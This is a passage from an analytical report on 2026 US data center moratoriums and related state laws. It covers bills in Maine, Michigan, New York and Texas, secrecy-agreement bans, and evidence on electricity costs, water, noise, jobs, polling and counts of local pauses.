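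Mills objected to the bill because of one project, a $550 million data center at the former Androscoggin Mill in the town of Jay. The paper mill closed in 2023, when it accounted for about 22 percent of the town's tax base. Mills wrote to legislators that a moratorium was "appropriate" because of the effects of massive data centers on the environment and electricity rates in other states. *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, from the Maine Governor's Office, says she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. The town had worked on the project for two years, after earlier plans for the site failed. Mills expected more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and said the developers would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.

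Seth Berry, director of the advocacy group Our Power, called the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse" (Route Fifty, *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban*, 2026). That seems unfair to Mills, who had pushed for the exemption before the bill reached her, but lawmakers voted it down. On the day of the veto she also signed LD 713, which excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs. Her critics have a better argument that the veto was disproportionate, since she let every other large project in Maine go ahead in order to save one.

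A drawback of statewide pauses is that towns that want a data center, such as Jay, cannot opt out. If pauses were left to local governments, Jay could have chosen not to adopt one.

Supporters fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override the veto, so the pause did not take effect. Mills then created a 15-member council by executive order to study data centers, with recommendations due by January 29, 2027, according to the Maine Governor's Office (*Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*).

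Representative Melanie Sachs, who sponsored LD 307, urged towns to consider moratoriums of their own. Budion (2026), in *Local officials look to pause data center development after state moratorium veto*, reported that Sanford adopted a 91-day pause on May 19, which stalled a proposal for a 1,000-acre site. Brunswick and Westbrook advanced stricter measures than the state's, which would cover data centers above 1 megawatt in Brunswick and of any size in Westbrook. Brunswick Councilor Richard Ellis called the local measures "kind of a stopgap" until the legislature could act. Sachs thought the bill had helped even though it failed, because developers' undisclosed plans became public during the debate.

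### Michigan: three bills and a promised veto

In Michigan, a bipartisan group introduced House Bills 5594, 5595 and 5596 in early 2026. The bills would stop the state environmental department, local governments and the Public Service Commission from approving data centers until April 1, 2027. Unlike a township's pause, they would also halt power contracts.

The sponsors had different reasons for wanting a pause. Representative Jennifer Wortz, a Republican, told Planet Detroit that she was "not opposed" to data centers but worried about farmland and about new wind, solar and battery projects in rural areas. Representative Dylan Wegela, a Democrat, wanted environmental protections and feared that workers would lose their jobs to AI or that employers would use it to monitor them. The two could work together on a pause without agreeing on what should follow, but they might have found it harder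 to agree on permanent rules, especially on renewable energy.

The bills set no minimum size for the data centers they cover. Wortz said the group had considered exempting smaller ones but thought it could be difficult to choose a cutoff. Gwen Klenke of the environmental nonprofit FracTracker Alliance considered the lack of a minimum extra cautious, though she wanted a longer pause of 15 to 18 months. She objected that the state was getting its information about each project from the developer.

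Governor Gretchen Whitmer's spokeswoman, Stacey LaRouche, had said in February that any legislation that stopped the state from growing its economy and creating jobs was "an automatic non-starter and would be vetoed." Wegela admitted that the package was unlikely to succeed under Whitmer and the Republican House speaker, Matt Hall. He thought some politicians were reluctant to oppose data centers because technology companies, utilities and building trades unions were important donors.

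Supporters of a moratorium rallied in Lansing in June, joined by Perry Johnson, a Republican candidate for governor. Michigan Public's *Michigan lawmakers continue call for data center moratorium* (2026) also quoted Representative Joey Andrews, a Democrat who opposed a pause. He argued that the state's tax break already includes protections, such as a ban on passing energy costs to residential customers, and that false information on social media kept the public from knowing this. He favored more rules but said a moratorium would only delay the decisions. State Senator Jim Runestad, a Republican, expected a pause to "really get things rolling" on legislation.

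The local pauses partly support Andrews's objection, since several ended before officials had finished their rules. But a legislature has a larger staff than a township board. Brian Connolly, an attorney who teaches at the University of Michigan, said a state pause would especially help small townships, because many cannot afford a planning consultant. He also said that townships can already impose their own pauses, and that places that want data centers could lose them during a year's delay.

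Leaders of both parties preferred regulation. In its original form, the package would now have little effect, because even if it became law in December 2026, its pause would last less than four months.

### New York: the first statewide pause

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act. It would bar the state for one year from issuing permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, down from three years in the original bill. Developers would have to hold a public hearing in the host community, and utilities would have to create a separate service class for large data centers. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, also listed labor protections among its provisions in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

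On July 14, Hochul acted on her own and ordered the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing discretionary environmental permits for building or expanding data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Her Executive Order 62 applies to pending and new applications, and exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

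The order therefore does not ban construction. It does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary permit from the department could continue, but few of the largest projects are likely to qualify. A data center proposed near Massena, for example, would have 316 diesel generators, and the order can halt air permits.

The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide environmental study. The order sets no deadline for the study, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). News reports often give the length as a year, which is Hochul's estimate; ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) put it at "up to a year." The study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities.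 The only firm dates are for a separate proceeding on connecting large users to the grid, which has a conference due by the end of 2026 and a white paper due by February 12, 2027.

Hochul had reason to worry about the grid. By May 2026, data centers and other large users had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of demand, more than 8 of which joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

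The difference between a 20-megawatt and a 50-megawatt limit may matter less than it seems, because both would cover all five large proposals in New York that the Rockefeller Institute described. Those proposals, near Syracuse and in Tonawanda, Massena, Ilion and Albany, range from 180 to 635 megawatts.

The more important difference is that the governor can revoke her order at any time, while only the legislature can repeal a statute. The act would also create lasting duties for developers and utilities. WilmerHale thought Hochul's choice of an order might signal doubts about whether the concerns were well founded or how best to address them. Hochul has said she will seek legislation in 2027 on tax incentives and who pays for infrastructure.

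The act's pause may end before the state's environmental report is due. According to the Rockefeller Institute, the report is due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, six months after a one-year pause would end. But the North Dakota survey describes the report as a condition for lifting the pause. The institute lists the numbers of an earlier pair of bills, so its 18-month figure may come from an older draft.

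The act had not yet reached Governor Hochul on December 2, when Gonzalez spoke at a rally for it. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign it.

### Is the Texas pause comparable?

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, announced a halt to data center approvals in Texas until state agencies could audit the projects. Cobler (2026) called it a moratorium in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. The halt applies to connections to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state.

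ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 requests from large users, totaling more than 474 gigawatts. That is more than five times the grid's record demand, and Abbott said about 90 percent of the requested power was for data centers. Developers probably will not build most of these projects, since a company can request power at several sites before choosing one. An audit could help ERCOT separate the serious projects from the speculative ones.

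To pass the audit, a developer has to disclose who owns the project, what tax breaks it will receive, how it will get its power and water, and how it will limit the effects on neighbors. Abbott wants ERCOT to refuse a connection to any project that fails. He ordered the audit partly because some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use.

The audit turned out to be smaller than the announcement suggested. It would cover up to 300 projects, about a sixth of the queue. ERCOT was already planning to audit several proposals, and Abbott's order changed the schedule and added requirements (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). Industry leaders praised the plan, but policy watchers doubted that it would do much to curb growth (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*). ERCOT did delay Batch Zero, its first joint review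 of large connection requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

The Texas measure does delay projects, but it differs from the other pauses in this wave. It does not suspend zoning or building permits or give officials time to decide where data centers belong, and a data center with its own power plant and no grid connection could go ahead. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) calls it a "grid-connection pause," which is more accurate than "moratorium." The closest precedent is AEP Ohio's refusal of new large connections from 2023 to 2025. New York's order is closer to a local moratorium because it stops permits while the state studies the industry. Like the Texas measure, it has no end date.

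### Bills against secrecy agreements

In several of the disputes, residents learned late who was behind a project, and some officials could not tell them because they had signed nondisclosure agreements. AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development* argues that states should prohibit local governments from signing these agreements.

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states proposed bans in 2026 on government agreements that keep information about data centers from the public, but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed one (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). Delaware's bill, SB 312, bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing such agreements for data centers of 100 megawatts or more (Delaware General Assembly, *Senate Bill 312*, 2026). It passed on June 24 and was awaiting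 the governor's signature in July. It was not among the four energy bills that Governor Matt Meyer signed at a ceremony on August 26.

Michigan's House Bill 5399, which Representative Reggie Miller introduced in December 2025, would bar public officials from signing nondisclosure agreements when they discuss data centers. It had not left committee when lawmakers introduced the moratorium package. A second Michigan bill, Senate Bill 1049, from June 2026, would also apply to public employees and add a fine of up to $1,000, which the attorney general could sue to collect.

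Ohio's House Bill 695 has the same maximum fine but would also void any forbidden agreement. Voiding the agreement is probably the stronger remedy, because a $1,000 fine is small next to a billion-dollar project, and a developer cannot enforce a void agreement against an official who talks. A Pennsylvania bill would instead tie the sales tax exemption for computer equipment to a ban on these agreements.

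Developers have ordinary business reasons for secrecy. A landowner who learns that a large technology company is buying may raise the price, and a competitor may go after the same power supply. Economic development officials worry that companies will choose a state that keeps their plans quiet. In North Dakota, Governor Kelly Armstrong joined industry groups on September 1 to testify against a bill that would have restricted secrecy on data centers and other industrial projects (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). The bill included a penalty and an expiration date (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2026).

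Florida enacted a compromise, SB 484, which lets development agreements for data centers stay confidential for 12 months and then makes them public. A similar rule in Tulsa might have revealed Meta's role much earlier, depending on when the 12 months began. It would have made little difference in Urbana, where the council heard the details of Thor's project only six months after the company's first land purchase.

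A request for secrecy can also backfire. An undisclosed company asked the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma to sign a nondisclosure agreement and a letter of intent for a data center. On March 7 the council unanimously banned data centers on tribal land, Thompson and Richesin reported.

### Laws that require reports and notices

Rules that make companies report their resource use had more success than the secrecy bans. South Dakota, whose legislators had rejected a pause, enacted SB 135 at the end of March. Before a data center opens, its operator must tell local water providers how much water it expects to use, and a state board then sets a limit for that site. The operator must report its average use twice a year, and the board publishes the figures, which lets the public check them against the limit.

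Nebraska's LB 1010 requires annual reports from large electricity users and a benefits agreement with the communities a data center affects. Tennessee requires utilities, before raising rates, to publish a written finding that data centers did not cause the increase. That could be hard to establish because a utility's new power lines often serve many customers.

Oklahoma's legislature passed House Bill 2992, which requires a company that plans to draw 75 megawatts or more to notify the state utility regulator, the county commissioners and adjacent landowners within 60 days after it buys land. Neighbors would hear about a project after the land sale but before construction. They might not learn much from the notice if the buyer is a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, like the company that applied in Monterey Park.

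Michigan's Senate Bills 761 to 763 would set transparency standards for data centers' water and energy use and bar a data center from withdrawing more than 2 million gallons of water a day that it does not return. The bills had not left committee by early 2026. In New York, the unsigned act would require developers to disclose expected energy use, water use and wastewater, and to give 30 days' notice before the public hearing. Disclosure at that stage would be more useful to residents than a report after the data center opens, because they could still influence the decision.

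### States that limit local power

Unlike the states that considered pauses, West Virginia has limited local control over data centers. House Bill 2014, which Governor Patrick Morrisey signed in April 2025, lets the state certify large data centers and the private power systems that serve them, so developers seek one approval instead of many. Counties and cities cannot apply their zoning, noise or lighting rules to a certified project, so a local moratorium would not stop it. The host county receives only 30 percent of the project's property tax, while about half goes toward cutting the state income tax.

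Indiana leaves zoning to local governments but limits when they can apply new rules to a project. Under state planning law, the rules in force when a developer files a complete application generally govern the project for at least three years. A county can still pause applications, as Marshall County did, but it has to act before a developer files.

A state official can also discourage a pause without a new law. States Newsroom reported that Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator wrote that the county lacked the authority to impose one and threatened legal action.

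In 2026, most state proposals on siting aimed to preserve or expand local power. Florida's SB 484 confirms that communities can set stricter standards for large data centers or reject them. South Dakota's SB 135 forbids the state from preempting local limits or prohibitions, though a later legislature could repeal it. Pennsylvania's bill to pause building would also let municipalities prohibit data centers. That would be a significant change, because Pennsylvania's courts, like Michigan's zoning act, restrict a community's power to exclude a legitimate land use.

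### The federal bills

On March 25, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, which would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centers nationwide. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill on June 24, according to WilmerHale. The pause would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. That law would have to require government review of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and share the wealth it creates. It would also have to keep data centers from raising electricity bills and let communities approve or reject them. The bill would also require the Energy Department to publish details of each project, starting when the land is acquired, and would ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections.

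The local moratoriums have no such link to AI safety. Boone's, for example, would apply equally to a building full of email servers. Sanders's pause has no end date, and it would continue even if every town had good zoning and every data center paid for its own power. Thompson and Richesin thought the bill's sweep and vagueness suggested "theatrics." But the bill shows that Sanders sees data centers as a point where the government could slow AI itself. If neither chamber passes the bills before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

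## What residents feared, and what the evidence shows

Residents from Michigan to Oklahoma raised similar complaints about higher electricity bills, an overloaded grid, lost water, noise, diesel exhaust and secret deals. The evidence is strongest for higher bills, at least in the region served by the grid operator PJM, which includes Baltimore and Urbana. Water use and noise vary so much by site and design that national averages are little help in judging a project.

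### How a data center reaches a household's electricity bill

PJM holds capacity auctions, in which power plant owners sell a commitment to have their plants available in a future year. It uses a forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. When the forecast grows faster than supply, the price goes up for all capacity, including what existing customers need. Electricity suppliers pay that price and pass it on to their customers.

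Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction to data centers (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). That auction covers the year starting in June 2028. Over the last four auctions, the company attributes $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46 percent of total charges.

Much of this money is for buildings that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, unbuilt data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to the industry, Utility Dive reported. Customers start paying those charges in June 2027, whether or not developers have finished the buildings.

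The monitor's figures also allow a rough estimate of the cost to a household. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 and would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on the capacity auctions. The difference is $11.10 per megawatt-hour, or about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month, or $120 a year, if its supplier passed on the full amount. Through July the difference was slightly smaller, at $10.48 per megawatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026).

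This estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on transmission costs and on the price of the electricity itself, so the full cost could be higher. But PJM cautioned that the auction total is not customers' final cost, BTW Media reported, because some suppliers own power plants or have separate contracts and do not pay the auction price for everything.

Data centers explain only part of the recent increase in power costs. Wholesale power cost about $38 more per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Data centers' effect on capacity prices accounts for at most 29 percent of that increase, while energy prices, which spiked in January, account for 61 percent. An extra $10 a month also explains very little of the $1,000 BGE bills that residents described in Baltimore.

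### Why new demand can also lower rates

State regulators divide a utility's costs among households, businesses and industry, often by each group's share of peak demand. Those costs include any new lines, substations and power plants built for a data center. But the data center also helps pay for the existing grid, and other customers benefit if it pays more than it adds in costs.

In a simplified example, a hypothetical utility spends $1 billion a year, sells 10 million megawatt-hours, and charges every customer the same average rate. A 300-megawatt data center running at full power would buy about 2.6 million more megawatt-hours a year.

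| Case | Utility's yearly cost | Power sold (million MWh) | Average rate per MWh | Household bill for 900 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.00 billion | 10.0 | $100 | $90 |
| Data center adds $150 million in costs | $1.15 billion | 12.6 | $91 | $82 |
| Data center adds $400 million in costs | $1.40 billion | 12.6 | $111 | $100 |
| Utility spends $150 million, but the data center never opens | $1.15 billion | 10.0 | $115 | $104 |

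Rates stay the same if the data center adds about $260 million a year. Below that, everyone pays less.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, found that average electricity prices tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, identifies PJM's region as an exception. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in rates in a group of counties after their first data center arrived.

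Spare capacity probably explains much of the difference. A utility with idle plants and lines can serve a new customer cheaply, while a region short of power has to pay for expensive new supply. Past evidence may therefore understate the cost of serving campuses of 300 megawatts or more, which can use up a whole area's spare capacity.

### Special rates for very large users

Utilities and regulators have responded with special tariffs, which set rates and contract terms for one class of customer. In November 2025, the Michigan Public Service Commission approved terms for Consumers Energy's new data center customers of 100 megawatts or more. These customers must sign up for at least 15 years and pay for at least 80 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less.

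A month later the commission approved DTE's contracts for the Saline Township campus, which run for 19 years and have the same 80 percent minimum. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected that the commission had not held a full contested hearing before approving them. DTE says the campus will save other customers money. The second row of the table shows how that could happen, but it depends on what the new supply costs.

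Tariffs can also discourage speculative requests. AEP Ohio now makes large data centers pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request. After the change, requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

These terms protect other customers best against a data center that closes early or never opens. They are weaker over the long run, because utilities often spread the cost of a gas plant over 30 years or more. They also can't keep a regional shortage from raising PJM's auction price for everyone. Monitoring Analytics therefore wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay the auction planned for December until PJM had removed data centers from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

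### Can the grid keep up?

US electricity demand barely grew for most of the 2010s, then rose 2.6 percent in 2024, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Data centers used 192 terawatt-hours that year, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects 649 terawatt-hours by 2030, or 11.8 percent. The share could range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent, depending on how many AI chips companies install, how long the chips last and how hard they run. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (EPRI, 2026), from the electric industry's research institute, gives a similar range of 9 to 17 percent.

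Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers account for a third of the expected growth in electricity demand through 2030, so utilities would have to expand even without them. But the growth is uneven, and data centers could use more than 20 percent of the power in Arizona, Indiana, Iowa and several other states by the end of the decade, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

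PJM is already short of its target for reserves, the safety margin above expected peak demand. Utility Dive reported that the auction for 2026–27 fell about 210 megawatts short and the next one about 6,520. The latest auction fell 6,831 megawatts short. A shortfall makes blackouts more likely but not certain.

The gap could widen quickly. PJM, the regional grid operator, expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study by New Jersey's utility regulator. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that another study, for Pennsylvania's regulator, modeled a worst case with outages on more than 13 days a year, whereas PJM plans for no more than one such day in ten years.

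That worst case depends on data centers arriving as fast as forecast, and utilities have since lowered their forecasts. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of extra supply for data centers, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). PJM is under strain, but a forecast that can change this much in a few months is a poor basis for predicting blackouts in 2030.

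### Water on site and at the power plant

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. An evaporative cooling system removes that heat by evaporating water, usually in cooling towers. Each gallon that evaporates carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 100-megawatt data center that relied entirely on evaporation would lose nearly a million gallons a day at full power. In cool weather, it could cool with outside air and use much less water.

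Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same water and releases the heat through outdoor fans and chillers, somewhat like a car's radiator. After the first filling it needs little water, but it generally uses more electricity and may be louder. Developers sometimes also use the term for systems in which the loop beside the computers is closed but towers outside still evaporate water from another loop. A binding limit on yearly water use therefore protects a town better than a promise of closed-loop cooling.

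Power plants also use water, mostly for cooling. Berkeley Lab's previous report, from 2024, estimated that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion. *Data Center Electricity Demand Nearly Doubles to 8.9% by 2030* (2026), by the water consultancy Bluefield Research, also concludes that the biggest effect on water use is at power plants. Even a data center with closed-loop cooling could therefore increase water use in another county, unless its power came from a source that needs very little water, such as wind or solar.

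Nationally, data centers' on-site water use is small, equal to about 0.1 percent of what public water systems withdraw. Virginia's legislative auditor found that most data centers in the state use no more water than a large office building, though a few use far more. The industry can fairly cite these figures against claims that data centers are draining the nation's water.

A data center can take up a much larger share of a small town's water than of a big city's. The project in Augusta Township, Michigan, could use about 1 million gallons a day. If each person uses 100 gallons a day, Boone's 19,000 residents use 1.9 million, so a similar data center there would increase demand by more than half. Detroit's water system can serve 2 million people, and at the same rate of use, the project would add only 0.5 percent to their demand. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water on hot days,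 when streams may be low and residents are watering their lawns. At a place like Cedar Bog, even a small change in groundwater could do harm.

### Fans, generators and exhaust

Cooling fans are the main source of constant noise. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a data center's equipment produced 80 decibels at 50 feet, a level within the range Bommarito gives for hyperscale buildings, a neighbor would hear about 66 decibels at 250 feet, Tulsa's current minimum distance, and about 50 at 1,500 feet, the proposed minimum. Walls and hills can reduce the noise further, but noise from a long row of fans fades more slowly close to the row.

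In 1974, the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended that outdoor noise near homes average no more than 55 decibels, counting night noise as 10 decibels louder than it is. A constant sound would have to stay below about 49 decibels to meet that standard. In this example, Tulsa's proposed distance would come close to meeting it, and its current distance would be far too short. Common noise limits give little weight to low tones, so a data center's hum can bother people even when it complies with the rules.

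Diesel generators are loud too, but they run only during tests and power failures. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can aggravate asthma. Federal rules allow each emergency generator up to 100 hours a year of testing and maintenance and set no limit on its use in emergencies. Virginia's auditor concluded that the generators there run very little and that existing regulations largely control the harm.

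That finding may not hold for the largest campuses. If the operator of the data center proposed near Massena, New York, tested each of its 316 diesel generators for an hour a month, one at a time, a generator would be running for more than ten hours a day on average. A power shortage on the grid would also make longer use more likely.

On-site power plants are meant to run continuously, so they could pollute more than backup generators. A third of planned data centers would have their own power supply, mostly from natural gas, according to research by the firm Cleanview cited by E&E News. These plants may ease pressure on the grid and on other customers' bills, but they move exhaust closer to the neighbors.

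### Construction work, permanent jobs and taxes

Construction provides most of the work. A site with 1,500 workers for 18 months would provide at most 2,250 years of work. The 50 people who run a typical Virginia data center building would need 45 years to match that. Building trades unions therefore have good reason to support these projects, although a town gains less if the workers come from elsewhere and leave afterward. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), an advocacy group that opposes corporate concentration, argues that towns can expect few permanent jobs and even fewer in other local businesses.

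The tax benefits can be much larger. Virginia's state auditor found that data centers provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five localities with established data center industries. Where the share is high, residents may get better schools or lower tax rates without many new neighbors who need services.

States often pay for the incentives, while local governments collect most of the revenue. Virginia's sales tax exemption saved data center companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. A locality can also give up much of its own share, as in a Tulsa tax deal worth about $2 million for each permanent job. The benefits agreements examined in FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* focus heavily on money, including tax abatements and payments in place of taxes. A promised payment should therefore be compared with the tax the project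 would otherwise owe.

Revenue can also fall over time where a government taxes the computers, because they lose value quickly. Smith and colleagues assume that AI chips last about five years. If the owner stopped replacing them, the town would be left taxing a building worth much less than the original investment.

### How often officials signed secrecy agreements

Records requests and news investigations show that nondisclosure agreements are common. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that local officials had signed such agreements in most cases. Many officials also dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which can hide the developer's identity.

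In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had a nondisclosure agreement, according to a count by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby cited in AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Wisconsin Watch found such agreements in four of seven major projects, WPR reported. In Pennsylvania, Turner (2026) requested records on nine proposals in the governor's fast-track permit program for *Out of the conversation*. Four host municipalities had signed nondisclosure agreements, and a fifth stopped responding.

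Other investigations counted nondisclosure agreements but did not show how many projects had none. Spotlight PA (2026) found that Pennsylvania officials had signed at least eight. Louisiana's elected officials signed at least 54, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that eight cities and two counties in Minnesota had signed agreements, and that North Mankato agreed within five minutes of a developer's email.

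Not all local officials sign nondisclosure agreements for data centers. The mayor of Casper, Wyoming, said he had never signed one or heard of one there, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026). Journalists tend to investigate large, disputed projects, so the share of all data centers with such agreements is probably lower than these counts suggest.

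Local officials say secrecy helps them compete with other places, according to News From The States. But it also weakens their bargaining position, because a company talking to several counties knows what each has offered, while the counties may not know about one another. In St. Louis County, Minnesota, some commissioners knew about a proposed campus six months before the public did.

In Pima County, Arizona, nondisclosure agreements expire 90 days before a public body votes, and the county must then disclose the details, according to the AI Now Institute. Companies have time to buy land before the details become public, and residents have three months to respond, which many of the state disclosure laws do not guarantee.

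### What polls found

Gallup asked about local data centers for the first time from March 2 to 18, 2026, while the councils were voting. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of adults opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant. Sixty-three percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats opposed a local AI data center (Gallup, 2026).

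In an April follow-up, half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, which included noise. About one in five raised local quality-of-life concerns, such as traffic, and a similar share raised costs, including utility bills. Among supporters, 55 percent cited jobs, but only 13 percent cited tax revenue, which is usually the larger local benefit.

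Opposition remained high in August, when a poll for Heatmap Pro found that 75 percent of registered voters opposed a data center near their community and that strong support had fallen from 13 to 4 percent in a year, according to TechRadar (2026). *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), a poll for the technology policy think tank ITIF, found less opposition, with 46 percent opposed and 26 percent in favor. Another 28 percent took neither side, compared with 3 percent in Gallup's poll, so the choice of answers may explain some of the difference between the two. Data centers still had the least support of the ten kinds of development in the ITIF poll.

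The Pew Research Center asked about specific effects in January and again in the summer. The share of adults who considered data centers "mostly bad" rose on every measure, according to Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*:

| Effect on | January 2026 | July–August 2026 | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
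| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Concern about quality of life increased the most. People were less worried about jobs and taxes, and in January more people had said data centers were good for both than said they were bad, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas*.

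Most people who hold these opinions do not know of a data center near their home. Fortune (2026) reported that about 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of one, but only 8 percent say they are sure there is one nearby. Many existing data centers evidently attract little notice. This is somewhat reassuring about small ones, but few of their neighbors have lived near anything like the campuses that developers now propose.

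## How many places paused data centers, and how much construction they delayed

By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). That month the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that local moratoriums were likely to delay only three projects, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts it expected to open in 2027. The number of delayed projects is small because most of the places that paused had no large project at a stage where a pause would delay it.

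### Why the counts disagree

On July 29, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, reported 54 local moratoriums nationwide, according to S&P Global. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* put the number at 100 or more that month. In August, the technology news site The Information counted more than 500 jurisdictions that had banned or restricted data centers, and Heatmap News, which covers energy, counted more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states. The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* reported both figures.

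The lowest count was almost certainly incomplete. Michigan alone had at least 52 communities with moratoriums in June. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, had already found more than 54 nationwide in May, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The highest counts include measures other than pauses. Tilton (2026) analyzed nearly 700 local measures in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, using data that the nonprofit FracTracker Alliance had collected by August. The measures range from 90-day pauses to permanent bans and include zoning updates. Local governments had enacted 84 percent of them, or nearly 590, and the rest were still proposals. The National League of Cities lists different types of measures separately. According to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), the league's tracker had at least 28 cities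 and counties with data center ordinances other than moratoriums, and four cities with development agreements. St. Louis, for example, negotiated about $15 million in community benefits from a proposed project.

A total can also count the same city more than once. Monterey Park adopted a pause in January, a ban by ordinance in May and a ban by ballot in June, so it would appear once in a list of jurisdictions and three times in a list of measures. Mason, Michigan, ended its pause after four weeks, so it belongs in a list of all moratoriums adopted but not of those in force. Detroit's council only asked for a pause. Charlotte's October vote extended its moratorium, which some trackers might count as a new one.

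Scripps's figure comes closest to the number of places that have halted data centers because it leaves out ordinary zoning changes, though it includes permanent bans and may include expired pauses. The total grew fast over the summer. The Information gave its June count in the headline *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*, and local governments passed more than 150 further bans and restrictions in July alone. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

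### What Bommarito counted

Bommarito's inventory stops at the end of April, but he explains his method in far more detail than the news sites do. He identified 222 ordinances, resolutions, motions and other official actions across 30 states, drawing on about 4,400 documents. About 207 of the actions mention data centers. He removed duplicate extensions, so a county that renewed the same pause three times should appear once.

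The paper's abstract refers to 222 communities that "have enacted" moratoriums, but a later section refers to measures "enacted or proposed" in just over 180 local jurisdictions, plus a few at the state level. The later description is safer to use because Bommarito acknowledges that the Michigan figure includes pending proposals.

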